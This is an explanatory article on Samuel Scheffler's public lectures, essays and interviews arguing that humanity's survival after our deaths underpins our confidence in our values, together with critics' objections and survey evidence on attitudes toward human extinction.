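# Samuel Scheffler's public essays and talks on the afterlife and humanity's future

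## What does Scheffler mean by "the afterlife", and where has he argued for it in public?

Samuel Scheffler is a moral and political philosopher at New York University. He wrote *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) and later work on equality, tradition, tolerance and the moral weight of personal relationships. Since 2012 he has repeatedly discussed, in lectures, books and broadcasts, why it matters to people now alive that humanity continues after they die.

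Scheffler argues that humanity's survival after our deaths matters to us more than we notice, and in one respect more than our own survival does. People know that they will die, and most of them go on working, bringing up children and making plans without feeling that death makes these things pointless. In *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, an essay for the *New York Times*, Scheffler argues that many of the same activities would seem pointless to them if they learned that humanity was about to disappear. He grants that many people are terrified of dying, but he is comparing only how each prospect would affect their confidence that the things they spend their lives on are worth doing.

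### The personal and the collective afterlife

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) admitted to his audience at Berkeley that the title of his lectures was "a bit of a tease". He does not believe in a personal afterlife, the usual sense of the term, in which an individual survives as a conscious being after biological death. He takes for granted, and supposes that most people do too, that other human beings will go on living on earth after he has died. This is the collective afterlife. He often calls it just "the afterlife", so it is clearer to keep the adjective, which NYU Law (2012) quoted in reporting the lectures.

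The collective afterlife is the continued existence of other people after one's own death. It doesn't involve a soul living on, and it doesn't require anyone's memory or reputation to survive. For a woman who died in 1900, it includes everyone alive today, whether or not they have heard of her. They need not be her descendants, since Scheffler's claim concerns the human race in general, according to the BBC's description of *Samuel Scheffler on the Afterlife* (2015). He told the Berkeley audience that human life could end in a catastrophe at any time and will end eventually. He is interested in the more limited assumption that people will be around for a good long while after one's own death.

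He makes two claims about this assumption. The first is that we care, for its own sake, whether there will be people after us. The second is that we need to be confident there will be in order to keep caring about many other things, from medical research to writing novels. His talks for general audiences rely mainly on the second claim. That claim is about what people believe, so an asteroid that no astronomer had detected would not change anyone's confidence.

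### What it is to value something

Scheffler begins the Berkeley lectures by clarifying what it means for something to "matter", using an account of valuing that he had set out in *Equality and Tradition* (2010). On this account, a person who values something believes that it is valuable, but she is also emotionally vulnerable to how it fares, so she may be glad, anxious or angry about it. She experiences those emotions as deserved responses to what has happened. She also treats certain facts about the thing as reasons for action when deciding what to do.

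A person can believe that something is valuable without valuing it. A man who has not borrowed a book in thirty years can sincerely believe that his town library is valuable, but the volunteer who runs its Saturday reading group values it. When the council proposes to close the library, she is upset, thinks her reaction is warranted, and sees the closure as a reason to go to the meeting and object. The man may agree with everything she says but not go to the meeting himself.

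Scheffler thinks the connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to last is close to a conceptual one. If the volunteer shrugged when the bulldozers came, her friends would begin to doubt that she had ever valued the library much. He calls this a conservative dimension of our attitudes, though he does not mean the word in a party-political sense, and it became central to his later lectures at Oxford.

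The account also explains what it means for an activity to lose its value for someone. Her reasons for engaging in it may seem weaker to her, she may become less emotionally invested in it, or she may believe less firmly that it is worthwhile. In the extreme case, each of these disappears entirely. Someone can be sad without any of these changes. A cellist who learned that the world was ending might weep through every rehearsal and still value playing as much as ever. Evidence that people would be distressed by the end of humanity is therefore not by itself evidence for the claim about confidence.

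Scheffler borrows from the philosopher David Lewis a "wait-and-see" use of "we", by which he means himself and whoever turns out to share his attitudes. He is more cautious than Lewis, since he concedes from the start that these attitudes are not universal. In the first instance, he is describing people who, like him, do not expect to survive their own deaths. A single reader who lacks the attitudes therefore does not refute him, but the reach of his conclusions depends on how many people recognise themselves in the description, which Scheffler cannot settle by argument.

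### The lectures, broadcasts and books

Scheffler delivered the Berkeley lectures, part of the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, between 13 and 15 March 2012. In the first, "How People Who Don't Yet Exist Matter More to Us Than People Who Do", he imagined humanity ending, once by an asteroid and once by universal infertility, to argue that our confidence in the value of what we do depends on our confidence that others will live after us. In the second, "How the Present Depends on the Future", he argued that people judge what is important within the frame of humanity as a continuing historical project, even when their aims are entirely individual. The third day was a seminar with his commentators, the philosophers Harry Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and Susan Wolf. The full text of both lectures is available from the Tanner series and is a good starting point for readers who want the argument with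 its qualifications.

Scheffler took the argument to a wider public the following year. *Philosophy Bites*, David Edmonds and Nigel Warburton's podcast of short interviews, released an episode with him on 20 July 2013. On 21 September, the *New York Times* published his essay in The Stone, its forum for contemporary philosophers. It is his only Stone essay on the subject and can be read in ten minutes. In the lecture he had grouped vulnerable projects into those whose success may lie far in the future and those that benefit large numbers of people over a long time. In the essay he used people as examples instead, including an engineer who makes bridges safe against earthquakes and a carpenter who cares about building things to last. He ended with the practical point that climate change and nuclear proliferation threaten our descendants, who depend on us, and that we also depend on them if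 our own lives are to flourish. NYU's law school magazine reprinted the whole essay in 2014, and Peter Catapano and Simon Critchley included it in their 2017 anthology *Modern Ethics in 77 Arguments*.

The lectures became a book, *Death and the Afterlife*, in October 2013 (Scheffler 2013). It adds a third lecture, which Scheffler had given in Chicago the year before the Berkeley pair, and his reply to comments by Frankfurt, Shiffrin, Wolf and the volume's editor, Niko Kolodny. In the Chicago lecture, which concerns the death of the individual rather than the species, Scheffler argues that fear of death is not unreasonable, but that living for ever would undermine our values much as imminent extinction would. Together, the lectures imply that we must die and others must live on if we are to lead what he calls a value-laden life, one of wholehearted engagement in activities and relationships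 that we value. He also discusses individual death in a piece for Oxford University Press's blog, where he considers a suggestion he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, that people want to go on living and yet want to lose themselves in something other than themselves.

After the book came out, NPR's *All Things Considered* interviewed Scheffler for a series on what different faiths believe comes after death. Scheffler, who is not a believer, compared his view with that of religious people. Many of them think that life would lose its purpose without a personal afterlife, and he thinks something similar about the collective one. The difference, he remarked in NPR's *A Philosopher's 'Afterlife'*, is that people can take steps to make his kind of afterlife more or less likely. He also brought up the boy in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe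 will end in billions of years. Scheffler said the scene is funny, but that the boy might have a point if the end were ten or twenty years away. NPR published extended highlights of the interview in writing. The New Books podcast interviewed him in 2014.

The BBC recorded an edition of *Analysis*, its Radio 4 current-affairs series, before an audience at the London School of Economics (LSE) on 18 June 2015. Edward Stourton interviewed Scheffler, who also took questions from the audience. LSE's *After Your Death* (2015) announced the event with the playful question of whether anyone would bother to attend if they knew the asteroid was coming. The 28-minute programme aired on 29 June and again on 5 July, and a recording survives.

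The American radio show *Philosophy Talk*, hosted by the philosophers John Perry and Ken Taylor, first aired its conversation with Scheffler on 1 November 2015. The recording comes with a detailed written summary. According to Philosophy Talk's *Living On Through Others* (2015), Taylor asked whether people in a dying world could live meaningful lives at all. Scheffler answered that his claim was not quite so strong, but that the possibilities for a rich and meaningful life would shrink considerably. He allowed that the effect weakens the further away the end is, so that extinction in 300 years troubles people less than extinction tomorrow. When a caller asked about God, he also conceded that some believers might face the end of humanity untroubled because they expect a personal afterlife, though he doubted that faith would keep every activity from seeming pointless. 3:AM's *death afterlife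 justice and value* is a text interview with him that covers valuing, the afterlife and immortality, along with his political philosophy.

Also in 2015, Scheffler gave the Uehiro Lectures at Oxford, three public lectures titled "Why Worry about Future Generations?". He observed that much of the literature on future generations traces our concern for them to beneficence, the wish to promote the well-being of others, whoever they are. He proposed instead that people's existing values and attachments already give them strong reasons to want the chain of generations to continue in good conditions. He was building on his Berkeley lectures, which described how much we depend on the future, by asking what reasons for concern follow from that dependence. The three lectures were "Temporal Parochialism and Its Discontents", "Reasons to Worry" and "Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations".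 Audio of all three is online, and the University of Oxford's *2015 Lectures* page also has an abstract. Oxford University Press published the written version in 2018 as a book of the same name.

In September 2018 the BBC's *The Big Idea* broadcast *The Afterlife*, a nine-minute episode restating the infertility thought experiment for newcomers. Its presenter, David Edmonds, had also produced the *Analysis* programme and co-founded *Philosophy Bites*, so a good part of Scheffler's audience outside universities knows of him through Edmonds.

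In 2023 Scheffler returned to the subject under a new name in "Existential Catastrophe: A Multigenerational View". This was his Van Hasselt Lecture at Delft University of Technology, part of an annual public series on ethics, peace and justice in a technological age. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Longtermists, whose rival view had become more prominent by then, hold that preventing one should be among our highest priorities, perhaps the very highest, even if that leaves less money and effort for other serious problems. Scheffler agrees that safeguarding humanity's future is urgent, but he rejects their explanation of why and, according to the abstract in TU Delft's *Existential Catastrophe*, some of their practical advice. The lecture was recorded, and during the visit he also gave an interview to the Dutch newspaper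 *NRC*. Seton Hall University's *Sam Sheffler from NYU Lectures on Existential Catastrophe* (2023) announced that he would speak on the same theme in a philosophy series in New Jersey on 6 December 2023.

On 8 May 2025, Scheffler gave the Evelyn Barker Memorial Lecture at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), titled "Existential Catastrophe and the Love of Humanity". He started from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity faces a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. The abstract in UMBC's *Evelyn Barker Memorial Lecture with Samuel Scheffler* (2025) raises the question of how to respond but leaves the answer for the lecture. In a handbook chapter from the same year, *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, Scheffler (2025) presents our many reasons for caring about our successors as additional to moral motives for protecting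 them. The chapter is written for specialists, and his dispute with longtermism has so far reached the general public mainly in spoken form.

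## Why would the end of humanity trouble us more than our own deaths?

### The doomsday scenario

In both the first Berkeley lecture and the *Times* essay, Scheffler asks how you would live if you knew that you would have a normal life span but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. He admitted to the Berkeley audience that he had left out details that might matter, such as how you found out and whether anyone else knew, and that any answer would be unverifiable conjecture. He still thought some reactions were fairly clear.

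Few people would say that the asteroid doesn't matter because they won't be alive to see it. So events after our deaths can matter to us, and since we will never experience them, we must care about more than our own experiences. Someone might reply that what troubles us is the distress of thinking about the asteroid now, which is itself an experience. Scheffler answers that we wouldn't be distressed unless we already cared what happened to the earth.

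Few people would try to work out whether humanity's destruction was good on balance. It would end love and creativity, but also torture and genocide, and it isn't immediately obvious which outweighs the other. Scheffler infers that we want something other than the greatest balance of good over bad. This inference is weaker, since people may skip the calculation because they assume they know the answer. Scheffler concedes in a footnote that this explanation is possible, but says he finds it implausible and won't argue against it.

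Most people would feel dismay at the prospect of an asteroid ending humanity. On Scheffler's account of valuing, we should expect this, because people want the things they value to last. They can look after those things themselves while they are alive, and they write wills partly so that others will do it after they die, but the asteroid would leave nobody to do it.

Scheffler uses the example of a cancer researcher to show how dismay might turn into a loss of confidence in what one is doing. A cure may be decades away, so the asteroid makes it much less likely that anyone will ever find one. Even if she found it tomorrow, patients would benefit only until thirty days after her death. Either thought might weaken her motivation and her confidence in her work, although knowing that she will die, quite possibly before anyone finds a cure, has never done so.

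Scheffler accepts that this is ordinary good sense, since nobody pursues a goal that she knows is out of reach, but he finds it surprising how readily people work towards goals that they expect others to reach after they are dead. He also considers whether humanity's survival might matter to the researcher only as oxygen does, because she couldn't care about anything without it. A mineral deficiency might make her lose interest in her work, and we wouldn't conclude that the mineral matters more to her than her life. But she cares about humanity's survival for its own sake, and she would give its end, unlike a mineral deficiency, as her reason for stopping.

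Scheffler is less certain about other pursuits. Novelists and historians would still have readers, though not for long. Many people might decide against having children who would die no later than thirty days after them. The pursuit of comfort and pleasure seems the least vulnerable, but he wonders what anyone would find comforting in those conditions.

### The infertility scenario

A simpler explanation of our horror at the asteroid is that it will kill our children and friends. Their deaths would horrify us even if the rest of the world survived. Scheffler thinks we have several reasons for wanting some of the people we love to outlive us, and not all of them are noble. For instance, if we die first, we don't have to grieve for them. He also suggests that having people who will remember us lets us imagine the future as a place where we would still belong, "more like a party one had to leave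 early" than a gathering of strangers. These feelings are so strong that they could hide any concern we have for humanity in general.

Scheffler therefore borrows a second scenario from *The Children of Men*, a 1992 novel by P. D. James in which humanity has become infertile and nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Everyone now alive, including the people we love, can live out a normal life span, but then no one will be left. There are no victims we could name, because the missing people never come into existence. If the prospect still appals us, fear for our loved ones cannot be the whole explanation. Scheffler acknowledges that particular attachments would still play some part, since nations and traditions that people care about would die out too.

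James imagines a rise in suicide and a general apathy that extends even to sex, so the British government opens "national porn shops" to revive interest. Her narrator, an Oxford don, still tries to enjoy books, music and wine, but now rarely feels pleasure. Scheffler doesn't need every detail to be convincing, only the assumption that people in the infertility scenario would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He calls this the afterlife conjecture. He says he finds it plausible, hopes his listeners do too, and then stipulates that it is true. The conjecture concerns how people would react and leaves open whether that reaction would be justified.

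The novel supports the prediction less than it might seem to. In *Valuing the "Afterlife"* (2023), Avram Hiller, a philosopher at Portland State University, points out that James's characters hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them when they are old. Ordinary self-interest therefore explains part of the breakdown. In Alfonso Cuarón's 2006 film of the book, the factions keep fighting even after a child is born.

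### What follows about egoism

Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, but nobody lists this among the world's major problems. Scheffler told NPR that people aren't happy about this fact but consider it unremarkable, and that they would not feel the same way if no more people were going to be born. Everyone now alive would die at the same age in that infertility scenario, so the only difference is that nobody would come after them.

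Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the future existence of people we don't know matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love. If so, we are less egoistic than we tend to think. In the *Times* essay, he gives the example of a tycoon devoted to his own glory, who might find his ambitions pointless if humanity were about to disappear.

Inevitability doesn't seem to explain why we put up with our own deaths, since people in James's novel think the end of humanity is inevitable too and still regard it as a catastrophe. A better explanation may be that her characters are suffering from a disappointed expectation. They grew up expecting humanity to continue and then learned that it would not, whereas we have always known that we will die. Scheffler agrees that a change like this could have a dramatic effect, as it would if we grew up believing we were immortal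 and found out the truth in middle age, but he doubts that it explains everything. He suggests that people who had known since childhood that they were the last generation might never have acquired any confidence in their activities to lose. This is plausible, but it is a further conjecture, since such people might instead have learned early on to care about things that don't need a future.

Another objection is that the infertility scenario is catastrophic simply because it means the end of society, which our individual deaths do not. Scheffler replies that this only redescribes the concern. Society would end because nobody new was born, and nobody now alive would die any sooner. Someone horrified by the end of society in this sense is horrified that there will be no future people.

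Scheffler has the most trouble with an objection about old age. The last generation would have nobody to grow their food or nurse them, and knowing this, they might be less willing to support their own elders, who might in turn do less for theirs. Everyone alive would then have selfish reasons to dread infertility. Scheffler accepts that this explains part of our reaction. To test whether it explains all of it, he imagines "thoughtfully preprogrammed caregiver robots" that keep the last people comfortable. If we feared only a neglected old age, people with such robots would face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths. He does not believe they would. The example isolates the question well, but it gives a reader who thinks she would be calm no further reason to change her mind.

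### Depending on humanity and wanting to save it

The claim that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own is hard to reconcile with how people behave, since they take far more trouble over their own health than over the next century. But the claim could mean either that we are more motivated to secure humanity's survival or that we depend on it more to keep finding things worthwhile. Scheffler's argument supports the second reading. He thinks this dependence surprises us because we overestimate our self-sufficiency, and because we take humanity's survival for granted and so never experience losing confidence in it. When we compare our dread of death with our feelings about humanity's end, we are comparing an event we are sure will happen with one we assume will not.

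Scheffler also thinks that the prospect of humanity's end would sometimes motivate us more than the prospect of our own deaths. If he had to choose between dying sooner, with humanity surviving long after him, and living longer, but alone on earth after everyone else had died at once, he would choose to die sooner without hesitating. But he would also rather die along with everyone else than live on as the only human being, so he says his choice is hardly evidence of altruism. It mainly reflects his belief that there would be almost nothing worth living for without other people.

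In a footnote, Scheffler gives a variant suggested by Niko Kolodny. You can die sooner, with humanity surviving long after you, or live to old age, with humanity perishing when you do. Avoiding loneliness can't be a reason to choose the earlier death. Scheffler doesn't say which he would choose. The variant is a better test of motivation than his own example, but it brings back the sudden deaths of loved ones, which he had used the infertility scenario to exclude. In a cleaner test, humanity would die out through infertility, everyone else would live a full life, and you would say how many years of your own life you would give up to prevent the extinction.

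The dependence claim also makes the conclusion about egoism less flattering than it first sounds. In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Roman Altshuler asks why the collective afterlife itself matters to us. If people want successors mainly because their own projects would seem pointless without them, they need those strangers but may not care much how the strangers' lives go.

### Is the comparison fallacious?

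Hiller argues that even if Scheffler is right about how people would react, his reasoning is fallacious. The comparison involves four possible situations, because we could live indefinitely or for a normal life span, and new generations could keep coming or not.

| | New generations keep coming | No new generations |
|---|---|---|
| **We live on indefinitely** | We have both | We have only our own survival |
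| **We live normal life spans** | Our actual situation | The infertility scenario |

Scheffler observes that we don't regard our actual situation as a catastrophe, though we would regard the infertility scenario as one. But people in that scenario have neither indefinite lives nor successors. Their despair might be a response to lacking both, in which case we can't infer from it which they would miss more.

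Hiller illustrates this with someone who sets out across a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. If she loses the apples, she can survive on the oranges, but if she then loses the oranges, she dies. Suppose that having both kinds of fruit is worth 110 to her, having only oranges is worth 100, and having neither is worth nothing. By subtraction, the apples seem to be worth 10 and the oranges 100. But having only apples might also be worth 100, and if she had lost the oranges first, the apples would have seemed to be worth 100 and the oranges 10. Subtraction works only if the value of having both is the sum of their separate values, which isn't true here.

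Hiller says that to compare the end of humanity with our own deaths properly, we should ask whether people would swap their actual situation for one in which they lived on indefinitely and had no successors. He suspects that many would, though he presents this as an armchair conjecture and acknowledges that some might refuse only because they expect an endless life to be tedious. He also doubts that we take mortality as calmly as Scheffler suggests. Almost every death leaves someone grieving, and some advocates of life extension call human death a catastrophe.

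Hiller is right that Scheffler's two scenarios don't show that we value future people more than our own survival, a reading Scheffler invites when he says that they matter "more to us than our own survival." Scheffler's claim that we depend on humanity's future is easier to defend. We already know that we will die, so we can't rely on our own survival, and if the afterlife conjecture is true, we rely on humanity's survival instead. Scheffler even allows for something like Hiller's point when he grants that a secure value-laden life may require belief in either a personal afterlife or a collective one. He can reasonably say that people who know they will die depend on humanity having a future, but his argument doesn't show that they would depend on it as much if they expected to live indefinitely.

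Hiller thinks the conclusion about egoism fails for a similar reason. Our concern for other people need not be selfish, even if we want to be part of something larger than ourselves only because our lives are short, and we would lose interest in others if they weren't. A woman who starts volunteering at a hospice because she is lonely can come to care about the patients, even if she would never have gone there had she been happily married.

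### What audiences and surveys show

The argument also depends on how many people would react as Scheffler predicts. He sets aside people who believe in a personal afterlife. Hiller objects that this leaves out many of the people most likely to find ordinary mortality catastrophic if they came to believe that death is final. Scheffler expects the reaction to be widespread among non-believers. He told Philosophy Talk that the infertility scenario would affect people without children as strongly as it would affect parents.

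Scheffler's own evidence is informal. He wrote in the *Times* that most people he had discussed the doomsday scenario with would find it profoundly disturbing. According to *The Jewish Chronicle*, he has spoken to enough audiences to have empirical evidence for his hunch that most of us would regard humanity's imminent end as a catastrophe. But people who attend philosophy lectures are an unusual sample, and they hear Scheffler's argument before they react. They may also find the idea disturbing without expecting to lose interest in their work.

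In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, the psychologists Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) ran five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. In the version published in 2026, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 69 per cent of participants in the first American study and 70 per cent in the Chinese one said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. About 7 and 9 per cent, respectively, said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Scheffler wrote in the *Times* that "virtually everyone" depends on the existence of future strangers. That is harder to believe if three people in ten don't call extinction bad. But someone could give a detached answer on a questionnaire and still be shaken if extinction were really coming, so the results don't refute him.

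The same researchers found that the median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to be around 30 per cent before preventing it became society's highest priority. This is evidence about how motivated people are to protect humanity, but they could still depend on its survival far more than they realise.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports the closest survey to the infertility scenario. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most ranked these from best to worst in that order, and the researchers then asked them which step was the greater loss. In a British sample, only 23 per cent chose the step from 80 to 100 per cent, which ends humanity. In a separate group, which considered catastrophes that left people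 unable to have children instead of killing them, 47 per cent chose it. In an American sample, the corresponding figures were 19 and 29 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The British result fits Scheffler's suspicion that horror at the deaths of particular people can hide a concern for humanity as such. So does Schubert and colleagues' finding that half of another British group chose the final step as the worse one when a short text asked them to consider the long-term consequences. But even when the scenario involved infertility instead of killing, more than half of the British participants thought the step to 80 per cent infertility was worse than the step from there to extinction. All the participants judged how bad an outcome would be for the world, not whether their own jobs or friendships would seem less worthwhile.

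There is also some evidence that people value humanity's continuation for its own sake. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report that people preferred a smaller population that lasts longer, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that dies out sooner. This supports Scheffler's claim that we care whether there will be people after us, but it doesn't measure how much our confidence in our own activities depends on them.

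A researcher could test the afterlife conjecture more directly by describing the infertility scenario to non-believers, assuring them of a comfortable old age, and asking how worthwhile their present activities would seem. A comparison group could answer the same questions after thinking about their own deaths. The answers would still be predictions, and people may be poor at predicting how they would feel in a world so unlike their own.

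Some people already believe that the end is near. In IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end*, the psychologist Matthew Billet describes such beliefs as surprisingly common across North America. The main survey covered 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion, according to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*. If non-religious people who hold this belief still plan careers and renovate their kitchens, that would count against Scheffler's conjecture, though a vague belief that the world will end is much weaker than the certainty he asks us to imagine. Billet's team studied how these beliefs shape responses to threats such as climate change, and did not measure whether people who held them found their daily activities less worthwhile.

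## Would our activities lose their value if humanity had no future?

The afterlife conjecture is a prediction that people would lose confidence in much of what they do if humanity were about to die out. Even if the prediction is right, those people might be mistaken. Someone with severe depression can become convinced that her work is worthless when it is as good as ever. Scheffler begins his second Berkeley lecture by asking what the conjecture implies about value itself.

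### Three dependency theses

Scheffler distinguishes three claims. The attitudinal dependency thesis is that our caring about many things depends on our confidence in a collective afterlife. The evaluative dependency thesis is that those things are valuable only if there is a collective afterlife, whatever anyone believes. The justificatory dependency thesis is that we have good reason to care about them only if there is one.

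The three theses have different implications when people's beliefs about the future are false. Imagine an architect who is designing a concert hall while an undetected asteroid approaches the earth. She is confident about the future, so the attitudinal thesis gives us no reason to expect her to lose interest. But if the other two theses are true, her design is already less valuable than she thinks, and she has less reason to care about it.

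To test our own view, Scheffler asks us to imagine that we have stopped caring about our activities because we know that humanity is about to disappear. An all-powerful being offers either to restore humanity's future, along with our justified belief in it, or to give us a drug that makes us falsely believe that humanity has a future. Either would make things matter to us again, but Scheffler expects that we wouldn't think the two offers equally good, because before taking the drug we would expect it to make our activities seem valuable without making them so.

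If Scheffler is right, we tacitly accept the evaluative and justificatory theses, but they could still be false, as he openly says. The afterlife conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal thesis. It supports the other two indirectly, as descriptions of what we believe. The woman with depression might also expect medication merely to make her work seem worthwhile. Scheffler's account of valuing cannot settle the question either, because, as he told 3:AM, he has not tried to say what value is.

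Scheffler finds it implausible that cancer research or efforts to secure a community's survival would be just as valuable if humanity were about to disappear. He is less certain about intellectual work. He imagines a historian who loses confidence in his planned research on Bulgarian military history, and a political philosopher who no longer sees the value of another article on John Rawls. We could say that they are mistaken, or we could learn from their reaction that the value of such work always depended on its place in an ongoing human history. Scheffler sees some appeal in both answers, though he calls the second tempting.

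Travis Timmerman, a philosopher at Seton Hall University, thinks people often shouldn't react as Scheffler predicts. *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* describes an artist, Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests won't discuss it with anyone else. While she is working, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will see the sculpture and enjoy it exactly as much as she expected. Timmerman thinks she would be misguided to consider it less valuable because the tradition of sculpting will die out, though he allows that reasonable people disagree. He adds that people who lost their future-oriented projects could take up equally meaningful ones that benefit the living, so their lives need not be worse overall.

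Alice is a harder case for the evaluative thesis than the historian, because she never expected her sculpture to contribute to anything later. The historian presumably hoped other historians would use his work.

### What would still matter

Scheffler accepts that some things would matter to us even without a collective afterlife. People in severe pain would still want it to stop. Friendship would probably remain important too, and might become more so as a source of comfort. But friends usually have interests outside the friendship, and it is hard to predict how they would fare if they both lost interest in everything else. The collective afterlife itself would also still matter. People in an infertile world would mind very much that humanity had no future, so the importance of that future to us can't depend on our believing that it will exist.

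Games are his strangest exception. In Monopoly, it matters whether you can put a hotel on your square, but only within the game, and all the players know this. News of humanity's extinction can't make the hotel pointless, because outside the game it already was. Yet Scheffler isn't sure that people would go on playing. Part of the pleasure may be a rest from things that really matter, and there would be less to rest from. On the other hand, people might welcome pretending that something matters as a substitute, like the characters in James's novel who dote on dolls and pets because there are no babies.

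The hosts of Philosophy Talk discussed simpler pleasures before Scheffler joined them on air. Ken Taylor said that a beautiful sunset helps give life meaning and has nothing to do with other people. John Perry asked whether a life could consist solely of pleasures like that. Taylor answered that it was a question of how much of a life is bound up with working for future generations. He also said he would go on writing his books if the world were about to end, for himself and for closure.

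Scheffler suggests that our idea of a whole human life assumes a place in a chain of generations. We think of enjoying nature, food or novels as parts of a good life, so without that chain, he argues, we can't take it for granted that an excellent meal or *The Catcher in the Rye* would be as rewarding. The same might be true of a sunset. Peter Stone, a political scientist who reviewed the book for *Metapsychology* in 2014, objects that this uncertainty doesn't support Scheffler's bleak picture of life without a future. Nobody has ever lived in such a world, so Stone distrusts everyone's intuitions about it, including his own. Scheffler himself called the lectures "exploratory and speculative" in his published reply to his commentators.

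### The limits of individualism

The conjecture also leads Scheffler to a claim about individualism, which concerns whether a person's values are entirely her own affair. He distinguishes this from egoism, which concerns how strong our self-interested motives are. Scheffler argues that even people who prefer solitary pursuits and have no wish to contribute to society have a sense of what is worth doing that is shaped by the assumption that human life matters and will go on. This would apply to a woman who spends her weekends alone repairing old clocks, though she may never think about posterity.

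He then goes further, claiming that the very idea of things mattering is secure only if humanity has a future. This is much stronger than the conjecture, which is about many activities, not all. It is also hard to reconcile with his exceptions, because people who wanted their pain to stop and cared about their friends would still have use for the idea that things matter.

Harry Frankfurt, one of the Berkeley commentators, agreed that individualism has limits but located them elsewhere. According to *Comments to Death and the Afterlife* (2014), a reader's online notes on the book, he thinks we need other people, alive now or in the future, to be aware of us in some way. If so, contemporaries might be enough, and the last generation would have one another for decades. This fits Scheffler's remark that he would rather die with everyone else than live on alone, since a lone survivor would lack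 contemporaries as well as successors.

Frankfurt also thinks Scheffler underestimates how many things we value for their own sake, including music and friendship. In a passage that Altshuler quotes, Frankfurt says an artist may find it enormously satisfying to produce a marvellous painting or string quartet, even if nobody will be there to admire it after doomsday. He says the same of medical research, which scientists could do happily without any future patients. He even sees a possible benefit in losing the future, because people might pay more attention to what is valuable in itself.

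Altshuler replies that someone can believe philosophy is intrinsically valuable and still see no point in producing more of it. He imagines Frankfurt alone with a quill and a scroll on an island that will sink shortly after his death, and doubts that most of us in that position would bother to write a response to Scheffler. He concedes that the example mainly shows the importance of contemporaries. He suggests that a future audience matters because artists need continuing approval to know that their work is good and not just fashionable. That seems a weak reason to despair, since a quartet written in the infertile world could have listeners for forty years.

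Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, supports Scheffler's conclusion on different grounds, arguing that it depends on our attachment to humanity's future and not on our contribution to it. This argument would apply to the clock repairer, who contributes very little. But attachment more easily explains why she would grieve for humanity than why her clocks would seem less worth repairing.

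Frankfurt and Susan Wolf both object to Scheffler's claim about the limits of our egoism. Mark Johnston, a philosopher at Princeton, summarises the exchange in his review of the book for the Boston Review. The objection is that if humanity's end would destroy my motivation to live a value-laden life, I have a self-regarding reason to hope that it doesn't happen. Scheffler replied that the word "egoism" isn't very important. This is reasonable, since his argument is mainly about our dependence on future people.

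### Losing belief in a personal afterlife

Many people have thought that nothing would ultimately matter if there were no personal afterlife. Scheffler says that besides survival, they hope for things such as justice, an explanation of innocent suffering and reunion with the dead. He describes birthday messages that families publish to dead relatives in the *New York Times*, and says he used to be puzzled by their confidence that the dead still read the paper. The collective afterlife can't provide reunion or cosmic justice. But he points out that people usually imagine heaven as living among those they love in a fair world, rather than being alone, and he takes this as further evidence that human valuing is social.

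Most people who don't believe in a personal afterlife still carry on quite well. They care about their work, fall in love, and have the usual hopes and disappointments. Scheffler contrasts this with the apathy he expects in an infertile world, and concludes that losing confidence in the collective afterlife would do much more damage than not believing in a personal one.

Scheffler's comparison is less secure than it looks, because he has observed how people live without believing in heaven, but not how they would live if there were no future generations. Religious people who predict that life without heaven would be empty are wrong about most non-believers. Someone who predicts that life without future generations would be empty could be wrong in the same way.

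Johnston has a different worry about the claim that the collective afterlife "matters more". In the Boston Review, he points out that the Big Bang is a necessary condition of everything we care about, but that it would be absurd to conclude that it matters more to us than the people we love. Scheffler can answer, as he did about oxygen, that we also care about humanity's survival for its own sake. Johnston then asks how much we care about it. He imagines that everyone you care about is in a prison that will be bombed in an hour. If you save them, humanity will be wiped out once they have all died natural deaths. He refines the example so that concern for the number of future people doesn't decide it, and admits that he doesn't know what he would choose.

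Scheffler thinks that even religious believers, who expect people to live on somewhere else after humanity disappears from the earth, would presumably lose interest in projects such as curing cancer. He says it isn't obvious how far the effect would spread. He also sees a danger that this expectation may reconcile them too easily to humanity's disappearance. He finds it remarkable that people who expect death to be final should be more threatened by the end of humanity than by their own deaths.

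The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews regrets that Scheffler and his critics ignore everything in religion except personal immortality. Much biblical teaching assumes that human life may end soon, yet still calls for compassion and help for people in distress. This is some evidence that people can expect humanity to end soon and still think it matters how they live, although people who expected God to end it had a consolation that Scheffler's non-believers lack.

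### Alvy Singer's homework

Scheffler thinks Alvy Singer, the boy in *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework, might have a point if humanity's end were near. But humanity will end eventually, so it is hard to see why only a near end should trouble us.

Scheffler takes it as a fact that we don't need humanity to last for ever, only for a long and indefinite time after we die. He isn't sure that we have a reason for this, and says he is open to suggestions. He guesses that we don't know how to fit something like "billions of years" into our thinking about what matters. He gave Philosophy Talk much the same explanation, that the numbers are too big to comprehend. But his example there was extinction in 300 years, and we can comprehend 300 years, since Bach was alive that long ago. And if we are calm only because we can't grasp the distant future, someone who could grasp it might have to agree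 with Alvy.

A better explanation works for some projects. If humanity ended soon, the cancer scientist's purpose would be defeated, while a distant end would leave other researchers time to finish her work. This explanation doesn't apply to a novelist's work or to Alice's ice sculpture.

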